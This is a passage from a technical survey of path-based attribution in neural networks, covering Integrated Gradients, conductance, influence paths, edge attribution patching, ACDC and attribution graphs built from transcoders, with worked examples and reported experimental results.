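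Adding up path contributions gives back older scores. The sum over all paths that start at one input is that input's Integrated Gradients score. The sum over all paths through a hidden neuron $h$ is its conductance, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, defined as the flow of attribution through the neuron:

$$\text{conductance}(h) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial h}\,\frac{dh}{d\alpha}\; d\alpha$$

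In the example, the conductance is 9 for $f_1$ and 8 for $f_0$. Their sum exceeds the total of 12 because both include the path through both layers. Conductances add up to the total only over a set of nodes that every path crosses exactly once, such as all the neurons in one layer of a network without skip connections.

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an image classifier by removing filters, which are groups of neurons that detect the same pattern at different places in the image. When they removed the filters with the highest conductance first, the classifier's answer changed after an average of 3.7 removals, out of 5,484 filters in the layers they studied. Conductance had a correlation of 0.79 with the drop in the classifier's score when a filter was removed. A simpler measure, the filter's activation times its gradient, reached 0.92, though they point out that removing filters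 one at a time favours it. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) uses the same integral for hidden units and sums it over channels. If the gradient is constant along the line, the integral is that gradient times the change in input.

Completeness does not single out one correct division. For example, suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, and the inputs move from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller input throughout. Switching the inputs one at a time and averaging over the two orders gives each half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer seems subjective. However, they argued that only methods that integrate gradients between baseline and input meet a short list of reasonable requirements.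 Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) showed in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that this claim is false as stated. The claim relies on a cost-sharing theorem that assumes greater demand never lowers the cost, but a larger input can lower a network's output. Adding a requirement repairs the claim only for scores of input features, which are the same for any two networks that compute the same function. The repair does not cover path contributions, because they depend on how the network is wired.

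### Paths in ReLU networks

In a network whose only nonlinear operation is ReLU, each neuron is either on, and passes its signal through unchanged, or off. Once an input has settled which neurons are on, the rest of the calculation is multiplication and addition. The output is then a plain sum over the active paths, those whose neurons are all on:

$$y = \sum_{\text{active } p} x_{i_0} \prod_{e \in p} w_e \;+\; \sum_{\text{active } q} b_q \prod_{e \in q} w_e$$

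Here $w_e$ is the weight of an edge. The second sum covers paths that start at a bias $b_q$, a constant that a neuron adds to its input. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) separates such paths by sign, where a path is positive if it contains an even number of negative weights. It proves that the gradient is the total weight of the positive paths minus that of the negative ones.

In a ReLU network, the product of derivatives along a path at any point on the integration line is the product of the path's weights if all its neurons are on, and zero otherwise. A path's contribution is therefore the change in its input, times the product of its weights, times the fraction of the line on which the whole path is active. If the network has no biases and the baseline is zero, no neuron switches on or off along the line, so the integral and the sum over active paths agree.

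With biases, the sum over active paths and the integral can attribute the same output very differently, because the sum breaks down how the network computes its output on this input, while the integral breaks down how the output came to differ from the baseline output. For $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, the neuron is off, so the sum attributes the output of 1 entirely to the constant. The integral gives the path from $x$ a contribution of 1, because the input changes by 2, the weights multiply to 1 and the path is active for half of the line from the baseline to the input.

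Attention does not work this way, because a head multiplies its values by attention weights that also depend on the input. *Playing the Network Backward* and several earlier methods hold the attention weights fixed and follow only the values. This keeps the sum simple but leaves out every path through a query or a key. In one experiment below, the strongest path runs through the keys.

### Influence paths and subject-verb agreement

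*Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (Lu, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper in this line of work to score whole paths with the integral. It studies how a two-layer LSTM trained on Wikipedia makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "the boys behind the tree run". An LSTM is an older kind of language model that reads one word at a time and carries information forward in a memory called the cell state, controlled by small units called gates.

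The baseline was the same sentence with the subject's vector replaced by the midpoint of its singular and plural vectors, which removes the grammatical number but keeps the rest of the meaning. The output was the score of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. The method divided the effect of the subject's number among all the paths through the gates and memories. In every type of sentence, the same path had the largest positive share. It enters the first layer's cell state, passes immediately to the second layer's cell state, and stays there until the verb.

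| Between subject and verb | Number of paths | Share of main path, singular subject | Share of main path, plural subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 47% | 33% |
| A prepositional phrase | 6,946 | 10% | 5% |
| A prepositional phrase and an adverb | 41,561 | 7% | 3% |

Even a 3% share is more than a thousand times what each path would have if all 41,561 contributed equally. But in the longest sentences, at least nine-tenths of the positive contribution came through other paths. Within the main path, two of the 650 neurons in the second layer's cell state stood out. An earlier team had found the same two by disabling neurons in the same model.

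When another noun comes between the subject and the verb, the model carries that noun's grammatical number along an equivalent path. In "the boys behind the tree", the singular "tree" pushes the model towards "runs". The model chooses the wrong verb form when this push is stronger than the subject's, even though the subject's own path is no weaker than usual. A single score for the subject could not have shown whether an error came from a weak subject path or a strong push from the other noun.

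To check the result, they set parts of the network to their average values and measured how often the model still ranked the correct verb above the incorrect one. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| What stays active | With a prepositional phrase | With a phrase and an adverb |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 87% | 96% |
| Only the subject's main path | 70% | 69% |
| Everything except the subject's main path | 51% | 55% |
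| Everything except the other noun's main path | 93% | 99% |

The third row is not strong evidence that the main path is necessary, because the experiment fixed nodes at the subject's position, which blocks every path through those nodes, including many besides the main path. The second row is more informative about the path itself, and its 70% is well below the full model's 87%. In the last row, removing a path that carries irrelevant information improved the result, but the experimenters had to know which noun was irrelevant.

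### From single paths to patterns in BERT

Listing 41,561 paths is easy, but the same approach fails for a transformer. BERT, a transformer that fills in a missing word from the words on both sides, has at least $10^{11}$ paths for a ten-word sentence, counting each attention head separately. In *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020) therefore scored patterns, which are lists of nodes that a path must visit in order. Each pattern stands for all the paths that do so. Its score is the average, over the integration line, of the product of the derivatives from each listed node to the next. The chain rule gives this score without listing the paths.

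Their search begins with a pattern that contains only a word and the output. At each layer, it adds the word position that keeps the most influence. A second pass refines every step to one attention head or to the skip connection, which carries a value in the residual stream directly past the heads. They used sentences from six grammar tests and one test of whether a review is positive or negative.

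Skip connections made up 75.4% of the nodes in the refined patterns. In sentences about farmers, for example, the subject's grammatical number stayed at the subject's position through most layers and moved to the gap only in the last one, through a single attention head. Explanations that use only attention weights miss signals that bypass attention in this way. Grammar patterns at the level of word positions contained 2% to 9% of the paths and carried 22% to 33% of the positive influence. The refined patterns contained fewer than two paths in a million and carried 14% to 21%. In the review test, which used a larger model, the refined patterns carried 1%.

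The patterns also suggest a plausible cause of certain errors. In the test sentences, BERT had to choose between "is" and "are" after a clause such as "that the teacher loves". It treated "love" and "hate" much like singular nouns, which pushed it towards "is" for a grammatically irrelevant reason. This push was weaker with "like", and accuracy was 82%, compared with 99% for "hate" and 100% for "love". These are individual cases, and the researchers call for more quantitative analysis of them.

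They then set every node outside the pattern to zero. With the position-level patterns, BERT was right 96% to 100% of the time. Patterns of the nodes with the highest conductance gave 71% to 95%, and patterns based on attention weights gave results close to guessing. The advantage over conductance suggests that choosing nodes as a connected route helps. But on three of the seven tests the reduced model beat the original, by as much as 99% to 73%. This is suspicious because the patterns included only words that push towards the correct answer, so selecting them required using that answer. With the refined patterns, accuracy fell to between 56% and 89%.

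### The strongest gradient path

*Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2023) shows how to search the same sum without a greedy procedure. The method modifies backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training. Backpropagation works backwards from the output, multiplying derivatives along edges and adding up the results at each node. It never lists the paths, so its running time grows with the number of edges instead of the number of paths. Du and colleagues replace the addition with a maximum, and the algorithm then returns the largest product along any single path in the same order of time. Multiplying by a negative number reverses which of two products is larger, so an exact search has to use absolute values or also keep track of the most negative product.

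They first tried this on a one-layer transformer that decides whether the first number in a list occurs again. Attention suits this task because the first number's query can match the key of a repeated number. The strongest paths ran through the query of the first number and the keys of the others, most of all the key of the repeated number. They then tested a six-layer BERT on 670 sentences with a distracting noun between subject and verb. The strongest paths from the subject mostly followed skip connections until the last layer, where they ran entirely through attention, with 76% of the gradient going through the keys. This agrees with the earlier results from the patterns about skip connections. It also shows that the subject has more influence on where the last layer attends than on what that layer copies.

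A second variant of the algorithm measures how widely the gradient spreads over paths. Du and colleagues expected harder tasks to need more paths, but their experiments on a set of artificial tasks gave clear evidence against this. The spread fell as difficulty increased in some tasks and followed a curve in others. The main limitation of this algorithm for attribution is that it uses only the gradient at the input, so it misses paths whose effect has levelled off there. It also has no baseline, so the strongest path need not account for any particular part of the output.

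### Completeness at every level

Liu and colleagues return to using the integral. They acknowledge that their path contribution is mathematically the same as an influence path. They add a common scale for comparing paths with larger parts of the network, and an algorithm that finds the strongest paths by this measure.

They define a subnetwork's contribution as the sum of the contributions of the paths that run entirely through it. A subnetwork can be a neuron, an edge, a group of attention heads or a circuit. If several subnetworks divide up the paths of a larger one, so that each path belongs to exactly one of them, their contributions add up to the contribution of the larger one, because both totals count every path once. For the full network, both totals equal the change in output. This argument is the entire proof of what they call hierarchical completeness.

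The theorem follows almost directly from the definition, but completeness is useful in practice. If a neuron contributes 1 and its paths contribute +10 and −9, completeness guarantees that the path contributions are in the same units as the neuron's contribution and account for all of it. Computing the contribution of any subnetwork takes one backward pass for each point on the integration line, with everything outside the subnetwork masked. The result is the subnetwork's share of the intact network's output, and does not predict what the subnetwork would output by itself.

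A small example shows what the extra level of detail reveals. Two inputs $a$ and $b$ feed the output $d$ directly and also feed a middle unit $c = ab$, which $d$ subtracts:

$$d = a + b - ab$$

If each input is either 0 or 2, $d$ is 2 when exactly one of them is 2 and 0 otherwise. Take $a = b = 2$ and a baseline of zero. The direct path from $a$ contributes 2. Along the path through $c$, the derivative is $-b$, which goes from 0 to −2, so this path contributes −2. The total for $a$ is zero, so Integrated Gradients would assign $a$ no importance even though both of its paths are active. The same holds for $b$. In this network, each contribution also equals the path's Shapley value, a score from game theory for dividing a joint result.

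### The silent neuron

The silent neuron described earlier, in the digit classifier, has near-zero conductance because its strong paths to the score for "3" cancel. Its conductance would also be near zero if all 16,384 paths were weak. Liu and colleagues found that some of the second-layer neurons it feeds had small totals because all their paths were weak.

They also checked how common this is across all 128 first-layer neurons and every combination of digit shown and digit scored. For each case, they compared the gross contribution, which ignores signs, with the net contribution. The ratio of gross to net was about three times as large when they divided a neuron's effect by path as when they divided it by outgoing edge. Dividing a sum more finely can never reduce the gross total, so the finding is how large the increase was. Three networks trained from different random starting points gave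 nearly the same distribution.

Their claim that paths give a sparser description depends on comparing fractions rather than counts. To rebuild the silent neuron's pattern of effects across digits with a similarity of 0.9, they needed a fraction of its downstream paths about 100 times smaller than the fraction of downstream neurons they needed. But the neuron has 64 times as many downstream paths as downstream neurons, or 128 times as many if one counts a single layer, so the actual numbers are about the same. For the network as a whole, fewer than 0.1% of the paths cover half of the change in output, compared with about 1% of the edges and nearly 10% of the neurons in a layer. The network has 1.6 billion paths, so 0.1% is 1.6 million paths, while 10% of a layer is only 13 neurons, which is a much shorter list to read.

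Liu and colleagues' most reassuring result is a comparison with path patching. They patched each of the silent neuron's 100 strongest paths in about 3,000 settings. In most settings, some of the other first-layer neurons were fixed at their baseline values. The contributions followed the patching effects closely, with differences much smaller than the variation between settings. Patching all the positive paths at once, or all the negative ones, also changed the output by close to the sum of their contributions. The integral therefore predicts the results of real interventions in this network, but the network is small and has no attention, and they did not repeat the comparison in their larger models.

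### A model of the retina

Their second application is a three-layer network that predicts how 36 ganglion cells, the output neurons of a mouse's retina, respond to natural films. Each of its two hidden layers has 16 channels, which represent cell types, so 256 paths lead to each ganglion cell. A cell's receptive field is the pattern of light and dark to which it is most sensitive at a given moment. For one cell at a moment of peak firing, three of the 256 paths together reproduced this pattern with a correlation of 0.95.

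The strongest inhibitory paths were active at the same moments as the strongest excitatory ones and met them in the same second-layer channels. This suggests that inhibition sharpens the cell's bursts of activity instead of constantly suppressing the cell. Each channel's score combines the two kinds of path, so these scores could not have shown where the paths meet.

The match at 0.95 is for one cell, but in all 36 cells the paths' gross contribution exceeded their net contribution, by a median factor of 6.2. Four recurring combinations of paths accounted for a median of 82% of the variation in path contributions. Cells that respond to increasing light used combinations more like each other's than like those of cells that respond to decreasing light. A second model trained from a different random start had almost the same decomposition for the main cell.

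Whether these results for the model also hold for the retina depends on how well the model predicts the firing of real cells. The median correlation between predicted and recorded firing was 0.42, or 0.60 after correcting for noise in the recordings. For the cell with the 0.95 match, the correlation was 0.57.

### Pairs of heads in a vision transformer

Liu and colleagues applied the method to attention in ViT-B/16, an image-classifying transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads each. They chose two layers at a time and divided all paths into four groups, according to whether a path goes through a head or bypasses the heads in each layer. They started with layers 3 and 9, using 50 photographs of pill bottles.

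Most of the output came through paths that use a head in one of these layers and bypass the heads in the other. Paths through a head in both layers contributed little in total, though some pairs of heads made positive contributions and others made negative ones. Some combinations of pairs changed sign from one pill bottle to the next, so an average over the class would understate them. The output divided similarly for three other classes (mailbags, tape players and convertibles), tested on layers 1 and 5, and much the same pairs of heads made the largest contributions in all four classes. The choice of layers affected the division more than the class did. With layers 1 and 10, nearly all of the output bypassed the heads in both.

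Liu and colleagues do not claim to know what any of these pairs compute. The experiment does show that the path contributions add up to nearly the full change in output in a realistic transformer. Bringing the error in the sum to between 0.05% and 1.1% of that change took 512 points on the integration line, compared with 64 for the digit classifier and 32 for the retina.

### What gradients can miss

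The integral depends on how the network behaves at every point between baseline and input, and many of these points are unlike the inputs the network receives in use. A half-faded photograph is still a kind of image, but Lu, Mardziel and colleagues note that their number-neutral word vector will not usually correspond to any English word. Integrated Gradients scores can also be unstable. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that in networks with ReLU or maximum functions, a tiny change in the input can shift the scores disproportionately. Path contributions add up to those scores, so at least some contributions must shift too.

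A path also gets no credit for output it would supply only if another path were removed. Suppose a network outputs the larger of two signals, $2x$ and $x$. For any positive $x$, the first signal is larger at every point between zero and $x$, so its path receives the entire contribution and the other path receives none. Yet removing the first path would only halve the output, because the second path would still supply $x$.

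Path contributions can miss inhibition in the same way. Liu and colleagues motivate their method partly by asking whether inhibitory paths veto excitatory ones, and the simplest veto is a neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(a - b)$. If $a$ goes from 0 to 1 while $b$ goes from 0 to 2, the neuron is off at every point after the start, so every derivative is zero and both paths contribute zero. These contributions add up correctly because the output did not change. But setting $b$ back to zero would raise the output from 0 to 1, which a single patching experiment would show. The integral detects inhibition when a negative signal cancels a positive one that is still getting through, as in the silent neuron, but when inhibition keeps a neuron off along the whole line, the contributions are the same as if no signal had arrived.

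## Edge scores and attribution graphs as summaries of many paths

A language model has too many paths to score them all, so most research on circuits scores edges. An edge is one component's output as one later component reads it. Since every component in a transformer writes to the residual stream, each has an edge to every component in later layers. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges by the count in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024), which treats a head's query, key and value as separate inputs. On the same basis, it has about $3 \times 10^{22}$ paths. The average edge therefore lies on at least $8 \times 10^{17}$ paths, and a single score has to combine them all.

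### Cutting edges one at a time

The simplest test of an edge is to cut it and see how much the output changes. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), an algorithm from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023), does this for each edge in turn. Cutting means that the receiver gets the sender's value from the counterfactual input, as in path patching. ACDC starts with the full graph $G$ as its candidate circuit $H$, works backwards from the output, and removes an edge $e$ for good if

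$$D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

Here $D_{KL}$ is the average KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's, and $\tau$ is a threshold the researcher chooses. Edges already cut stay cut during later tests. If a component has lost every route to the output, cutting the edges into it changes nothing, so ACDC removes them too.

Conmy and colleagues tried the algorithm on prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges, and an earlier study had found all 68 by hand. It was less reliable on two tiny transformers that implement a known program, where it recovered the exact circuit when it replaced the values on cut edges with zeros but performed poorly when it used counterfactual values. In one experiment, the order in which it tested the edges changed the result.

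The order of cutting matters whenever two edges can replace each other, because cutting one makes the other necessary. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC repeatedly on a copying task in five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Runs under the same conditions returned different circuits that performed the same function. They also found that circuits are commonly tested with every edge leaving a selected component kept, which can raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. A circuit may therefore pass the looser test because of edges that the algorithm had rejected.

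### One backward pass for every edge

ACDC needs a run of the model for each edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate, building on a shortcut by the researcher Neel Nanda. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), scores the edge from $u$ to $v$ as

$$\text{EAP}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial v}$$

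where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the sender's clean and counterfactual outputs, and $L$ is an output measure such as the logit difference. The gradient is taken at the receiver's input in the clean run. That input is a sum of all the senders' outputs, so the same gradient serves every edge into $v$. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge in the model.

The estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at the rate it has in the clean run, which is often wrong. In a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, the scores explained only 27% of the variation in real patching effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and were on average about twice as large as those effects. In the worst cases, Syed and colleagues found that the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off. Even so, on two of three tasks, EAP was better than ACDC at recovering the circuits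 that researchers had found by hand. The ranking of edges can apparently be useful even when the scores misjudge the size of the effects, although the circuits found by hand are themselves imperfect. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the edges that survive.

EAP fails completely where the gradient is zero. This rules out the KL divergence from the clean run as the output measure, since it is at its minimum in that run. Hanna and colleagues therefore borrowed the idea of Integrated Gradients. Their version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over $m$ points on the integration line between the counterfactual input $x'$ and the clean input $x$:

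$$\text{EAP-IG}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L}{\partial v}\bigg|_{x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')}$$

Five points were enough in practice. EAP-IG lacks the completeness of integrated gradients, despite its name. Suppose $u = x^2$ and $y = u^2$, with $x$ going from 0 to 1. Patching the edge from $u$ to $y$ changes the output by 1. EAP gives a score of size 2, because the gradient at the clean input is 2. EAP-IG with many points gives 2/3, because it averages the gradient evenly along the line, although $u$ changes most near the end. The path contribution from the previous section multiplies the two rates of change, $du/dx$ and $dy/du$, at each point and then adds up the products, which gives exactly 1.

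Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG with real patching of single edges on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG scores correlated with the patching effects at above 0.8 on every task, always more strongly than EAP scores did. But EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller. Its advantage came mainly from the 50 or so edges that matter most for building a circuit.

On one task that asks for a word's category, EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit, but real patching scores did not. Hanna and colleagues are suspicious of this result because the circuit may omit heads that lower the model's performance. *Beyond Patching* (2026) adds that scoring edges by KL divergence optimises the same measure researchers often use to judge the finished circuit.

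### Strong edges without a strong path

In a linear network, an EAP score is the sum of the contributions of all the paths through the edge. The sender's difference combines every path from the input to $u$, and the gradient combines every path from $v$ to the output. The score does not show which incoming paths continue along which outgoing ones.

Suppose A and B feed M, M feeds C and D, and C and D write to the output. M might pass on two separate signals, with C reading only A's and D reading only B's, or it might add the signals and send the sum to both.

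| Path | Contribution if M keeps the signals apart | Contribution if M adds them |
|---|---|---|
| A → M → C | 10 | 5 |
| A → M → D | 0 | 5 |
| B → M → C | 0 | 5 |
| B → M → D | 10 | 5 |

Each of the four edges into and out of M scores 10 in both cases. A researcher who follows the strong edges from A to M to D would describe a path that carries nothing in the first case. Path patching that changes A's signal only along the path through M to D would distinguish the two cases. Real models contain components like M, such as the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit, which carry both the repeated name and its position.

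High-scoring edges may also fail to connect to each other. Hanna and colleagues tested circuits of different sizes on subject-verb agreement. At 100 and 200 edges, the circuits EAP found included many heads with no incoming edges. Such heads receive only counterfactual values, so the researchers removed them, along with any edges this left disconnected, until nothing was left. The other methods avoided this problem because they gave a high score to the edge from the word embeddings to the first MLP layer, an edge that many paths in GPT-2 small depend on.

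Cancellation can make an important edge look weak, too. In the digit classifier described earlier, many single edges combined paths with opposing contributions.

### Gradients through attention

Attention causes a further problem, because gradients can be close to zero for the very scores that determine where a head attends. A head gives each position $j$ a score $a_j$, the match between query and key. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights $s_j$ that add up to one. Let $g_j$ be the derivative of the output $y$ with respect to the weight $s_j$. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, show that

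$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

If a head puts nearly all its attention weight on one position, the softmax is saturated. Every product $s_j s_k$ is then tiny, so the gradient almost vanishes, and paths through the head's query and key get scores near zero even if the output depends on where the head attends.

Edin and colleagues focus on a different cause, which they call attention self-repair. If two positions hold the same information, $g_j - g_k$ is zero. Their example has attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on positions with values 1, 1 and 0. Removing one of the first two positions moves its weight to the other, so the head's output stays at 1. The output falls only when both are removed. They found such cases in every input they examined, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset.

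Their correction, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), leaves the model's forward run alone and changes backpropagation in three ways:

- It recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, which spreads the weights more evenly. With two positions scored 10 and 0, doubling the temperature raises $s_1 s_2$ from about 0.00005 to 0.007, so this also helps with saturation.
- It treats the factor in each normalisation step as a constant. Otherwise, weakening one component makes the normalisation amplify the others, which hides part of the loss.
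- It divides the gradient by two where two quantities that depend on the same input meet in a product. If an input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, their product is 180, but multiplying the input by its gradient gives 360.

GIM then uses the ordinary EAP formula with the modified gradients. On a benchmark of several tasks and four language models, its average score was 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for plain EAP. The score is the area under a curve of faithfulness against circuit size. It can exceed 1 because a circuit without harmful components may outperform the full model. On a second measure, which ranks edges by absolute score and penalises any departure from the full model, GIM scored about the same as EAP-IG. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM's strength may be separating helpful edges from harmful ones.

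The softmax correction seems to account for the smallest part of the gain. Edin and colleagues removed each of the three changes in turn on the related task of scoring input words. For one model answering yes-or-no questions, replacing the top-ranked words reduced the output by 59% with full GIM, 53% without the softmax correction, 37% without the normalisation change, and 9% without dividing by two. They concede that dividing by two is too crude when a component affects the query much more than the key, and that the softmax correction assumes a perturbation always changes all the interacting scores together.

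The same comparison included an older approach, information flow routes, which Javier Ferrando and Elena Voita published in 2024. It uses attention patterns to trace how information flows across layers, without estimating the effect of an intervention. Its average score was 0.40, not far above the 0.27 for randomly chosen edges.

### A replacement model with linear edges

All these methods use heads and MLP layers as nodes, and a single MLP layer does many unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic use much smaller units, called features. They train an extra model, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of all the MLP layers from a large set of these features. Only a small fraction are active on any one token, and many respond to something recognisable, such as the word "digital" or a number ending in 6. Each feature reads the residual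 stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model. The largest one built for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original on half of a set of fairly difficult prompts. That is too inaccurate for tracing a particular answer, so the researchers build a local version for each prompt. They fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run, and add the transcoder's errors back in as constants. The local model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

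Because of these steps, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every route between them that passes only through attention heads and skip connections. The target's total input, before its activation threshold, is the sum of its incoming edges. Unlike EAP scores, these weights involve no approximation within the local model. Each edge is still a sum over many of the original network's paths.

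The resulting attribution graph has nodes for features, prompt tokens, transcoder errors and possible next tokens. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=" in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph shows one route that works out the last digit of the sum and parallel routes that work out its approximate size. Reversing the activation of the features for a number ending in 6 suppressed the last-digit route but left the size routes largely intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. Researchers outside Anthropic can draw such graphs for models with public weights, using the library announced in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

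### Adding up every route in the graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues calculate how much each one influences the output along all routes together. They replace every edge weight with its absolute value and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to one. This gives a matrix $A$ whose rows are targets and whose columns are sources. An entry of $A^2$ adds up the products of weights along all two-step routes between a pair of nodes, $A^3$ does the same for three steps, and so on. The total influence is

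$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The inverse gives the sum over every path through the graph without listing any of them.

Consider three nodes: a word $s$, a feature $m$ and an output $t$. Let the edge weights be 2 from $s$ to $m$, +3 from $s$ to $t$, and −3 from $m$ to $t$. In the order $s, m, t$, the matrices are

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

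The influence of $s$ on $t$ is 1, half direct and half through $m$. But $s$ has no net effect on $t$, because the two paths' contributions of +3 and −3 cancel. If the last weight were +3, the net effect would be 6, but both matrices would be unchanged.

Taking absolute values keeps cancelling routes in the graph, where a signed total might have led to their removal. But the influence score doesn't show whether routes cancel or reinforce each other, so a researcher has to check the signs of the original edges. Cancellation within a single edge is harder to detect. If two attention heads carry +3 and −3 from $s$ to $t$, the edge weight is zero even before taking its absolute value, and both routes disappear from the graph.

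With the default settings, the researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves one node in ten and about one edge in 500. A pruned graph can still contain tens of thousands of edges, so the researchers group similar features by hand before describing the main routes.

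### How well the graphs predict interventions

The local model matches the original on its own prompt by construction, so only interventions can test whether it works in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues switched off features one at a time on 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the size of these effects. Influence has no sign, so the test did not check whether each effect was an increase or a decrease. They held the attention patterns fixed during the interventions, which nearly guarantees agreement on direct edges. Agreement on indirect effects, where one feature changes another that in turn changes a third, is therefore more informative.

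The local model matches the original less closely as an intervention's effects pass through more layers. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). Over further layers the errors accumulated, and the size of the changes diverged badly. A long chain in the graph is therefore a less reliable description of the original model than a short one.

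The cross-layer design shortens the paths. In graphs for one example prompt, the average path from a word to the output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each layer had its own transcoder. Part of the reduction comes from merging repeated steps. On a prompt about Copenhagen, seven successive features for the city became features in the first layer alone. The merged graph is easier to read, but if the original model strengthens the signal layer by layer, the graph omits part of the mechanism.

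Transcoder errors appear as nodes with outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any route traced back to an error node stops there. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced to the words of the prompt, and the rest began at error nodes. With separate transcoders for each layer, only 37% could be traced to the prompt. When a prompt used scrambled letters to request malicious code, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the graph could not show why the model refused.

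Attribution graphs can also miss inhibition, because they contain only active features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people suppress features for being unable to answer. When the suppression succeeds, the suppressed features are inactive and don't appear in the graph. The researchers found this mechanism by comparing prompts about known and unknown people. Path contributions can miss inhibition in a similar way.

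### Explaining where a head attends

Fixing the attention patterns leaves out every path through a query or a key, so the graph shows what a head copied but not why it attended to that token. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer but omits the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which is how an induction head finds the right word. The path-patching experiments on induction could test that step directly because they treated keys and queries as separate inputs.

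The attention score between two positions is a product of a query and a key, so a natural way to explain it is to give a weight to each pair of features, one from each position. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features, and the computation may be spread across several heads.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, make progress on this by dividing up the weights instead of the activations. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents:

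$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Training favours a division in which each input needs only a few subcomponents and removing any combination of the others preserves the output, even when the combination is chosen to change the output as much as possible. The attention subcomponents typically span several heads. In one case, a query subcomponent that responds to certain linking verbs works with a key subcomponent to detect "it" followed by such a verb. This kind of explanation covers how attention selects a position, which an attribution graph with fixed attention cannot explain.

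### A graph of effects and a graph of computation

Bushnaq and colleagues also raise a more basic objection, that "explanations of attribution graphs are not explanations of computational graphs". A transcoder approximates an MLP layer with functions of a different form, so it is hard to connect the resulting explanation to the network's own weights and nonlinear operations. They argue that this makes it hard to predict the effects of editing the weights, or how the network will behave on unfamiliar kinds of input.

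An attribution graph records how effects added up on one prompt, whereas a computational graph specifies what the network would do with any input. The attribution graph's edge weights include activations from that prompt, and its attention patterns and error terms come from running the original model on the same prompt. For a new prompt, all of these have to come from a new run.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs are valid only locally, and they also study feature connections that do not depend on the prompt. Most of these connections were hard to interpret because millions of features share the residual stream, so two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together. The connections were much easier to interpret when the analysis included only features active on two-digit addition. For example, features for pairs of final digits, such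 as 6 and 9, feed features for sums ending in 5.

Subcomponents avoid part of the objection because they are pieces of the original weights, and researchers can run the network with only the selected pieces. But Bushnaq and colleagues also draw attribution graphs between subcomponents, and the distinction between effects and computation applies to those graphs too. Their model has four layers and 67 million parameters, so it is still unclear whether the approach can replace transcoders in models the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

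## Finding the important paths among exponentially many

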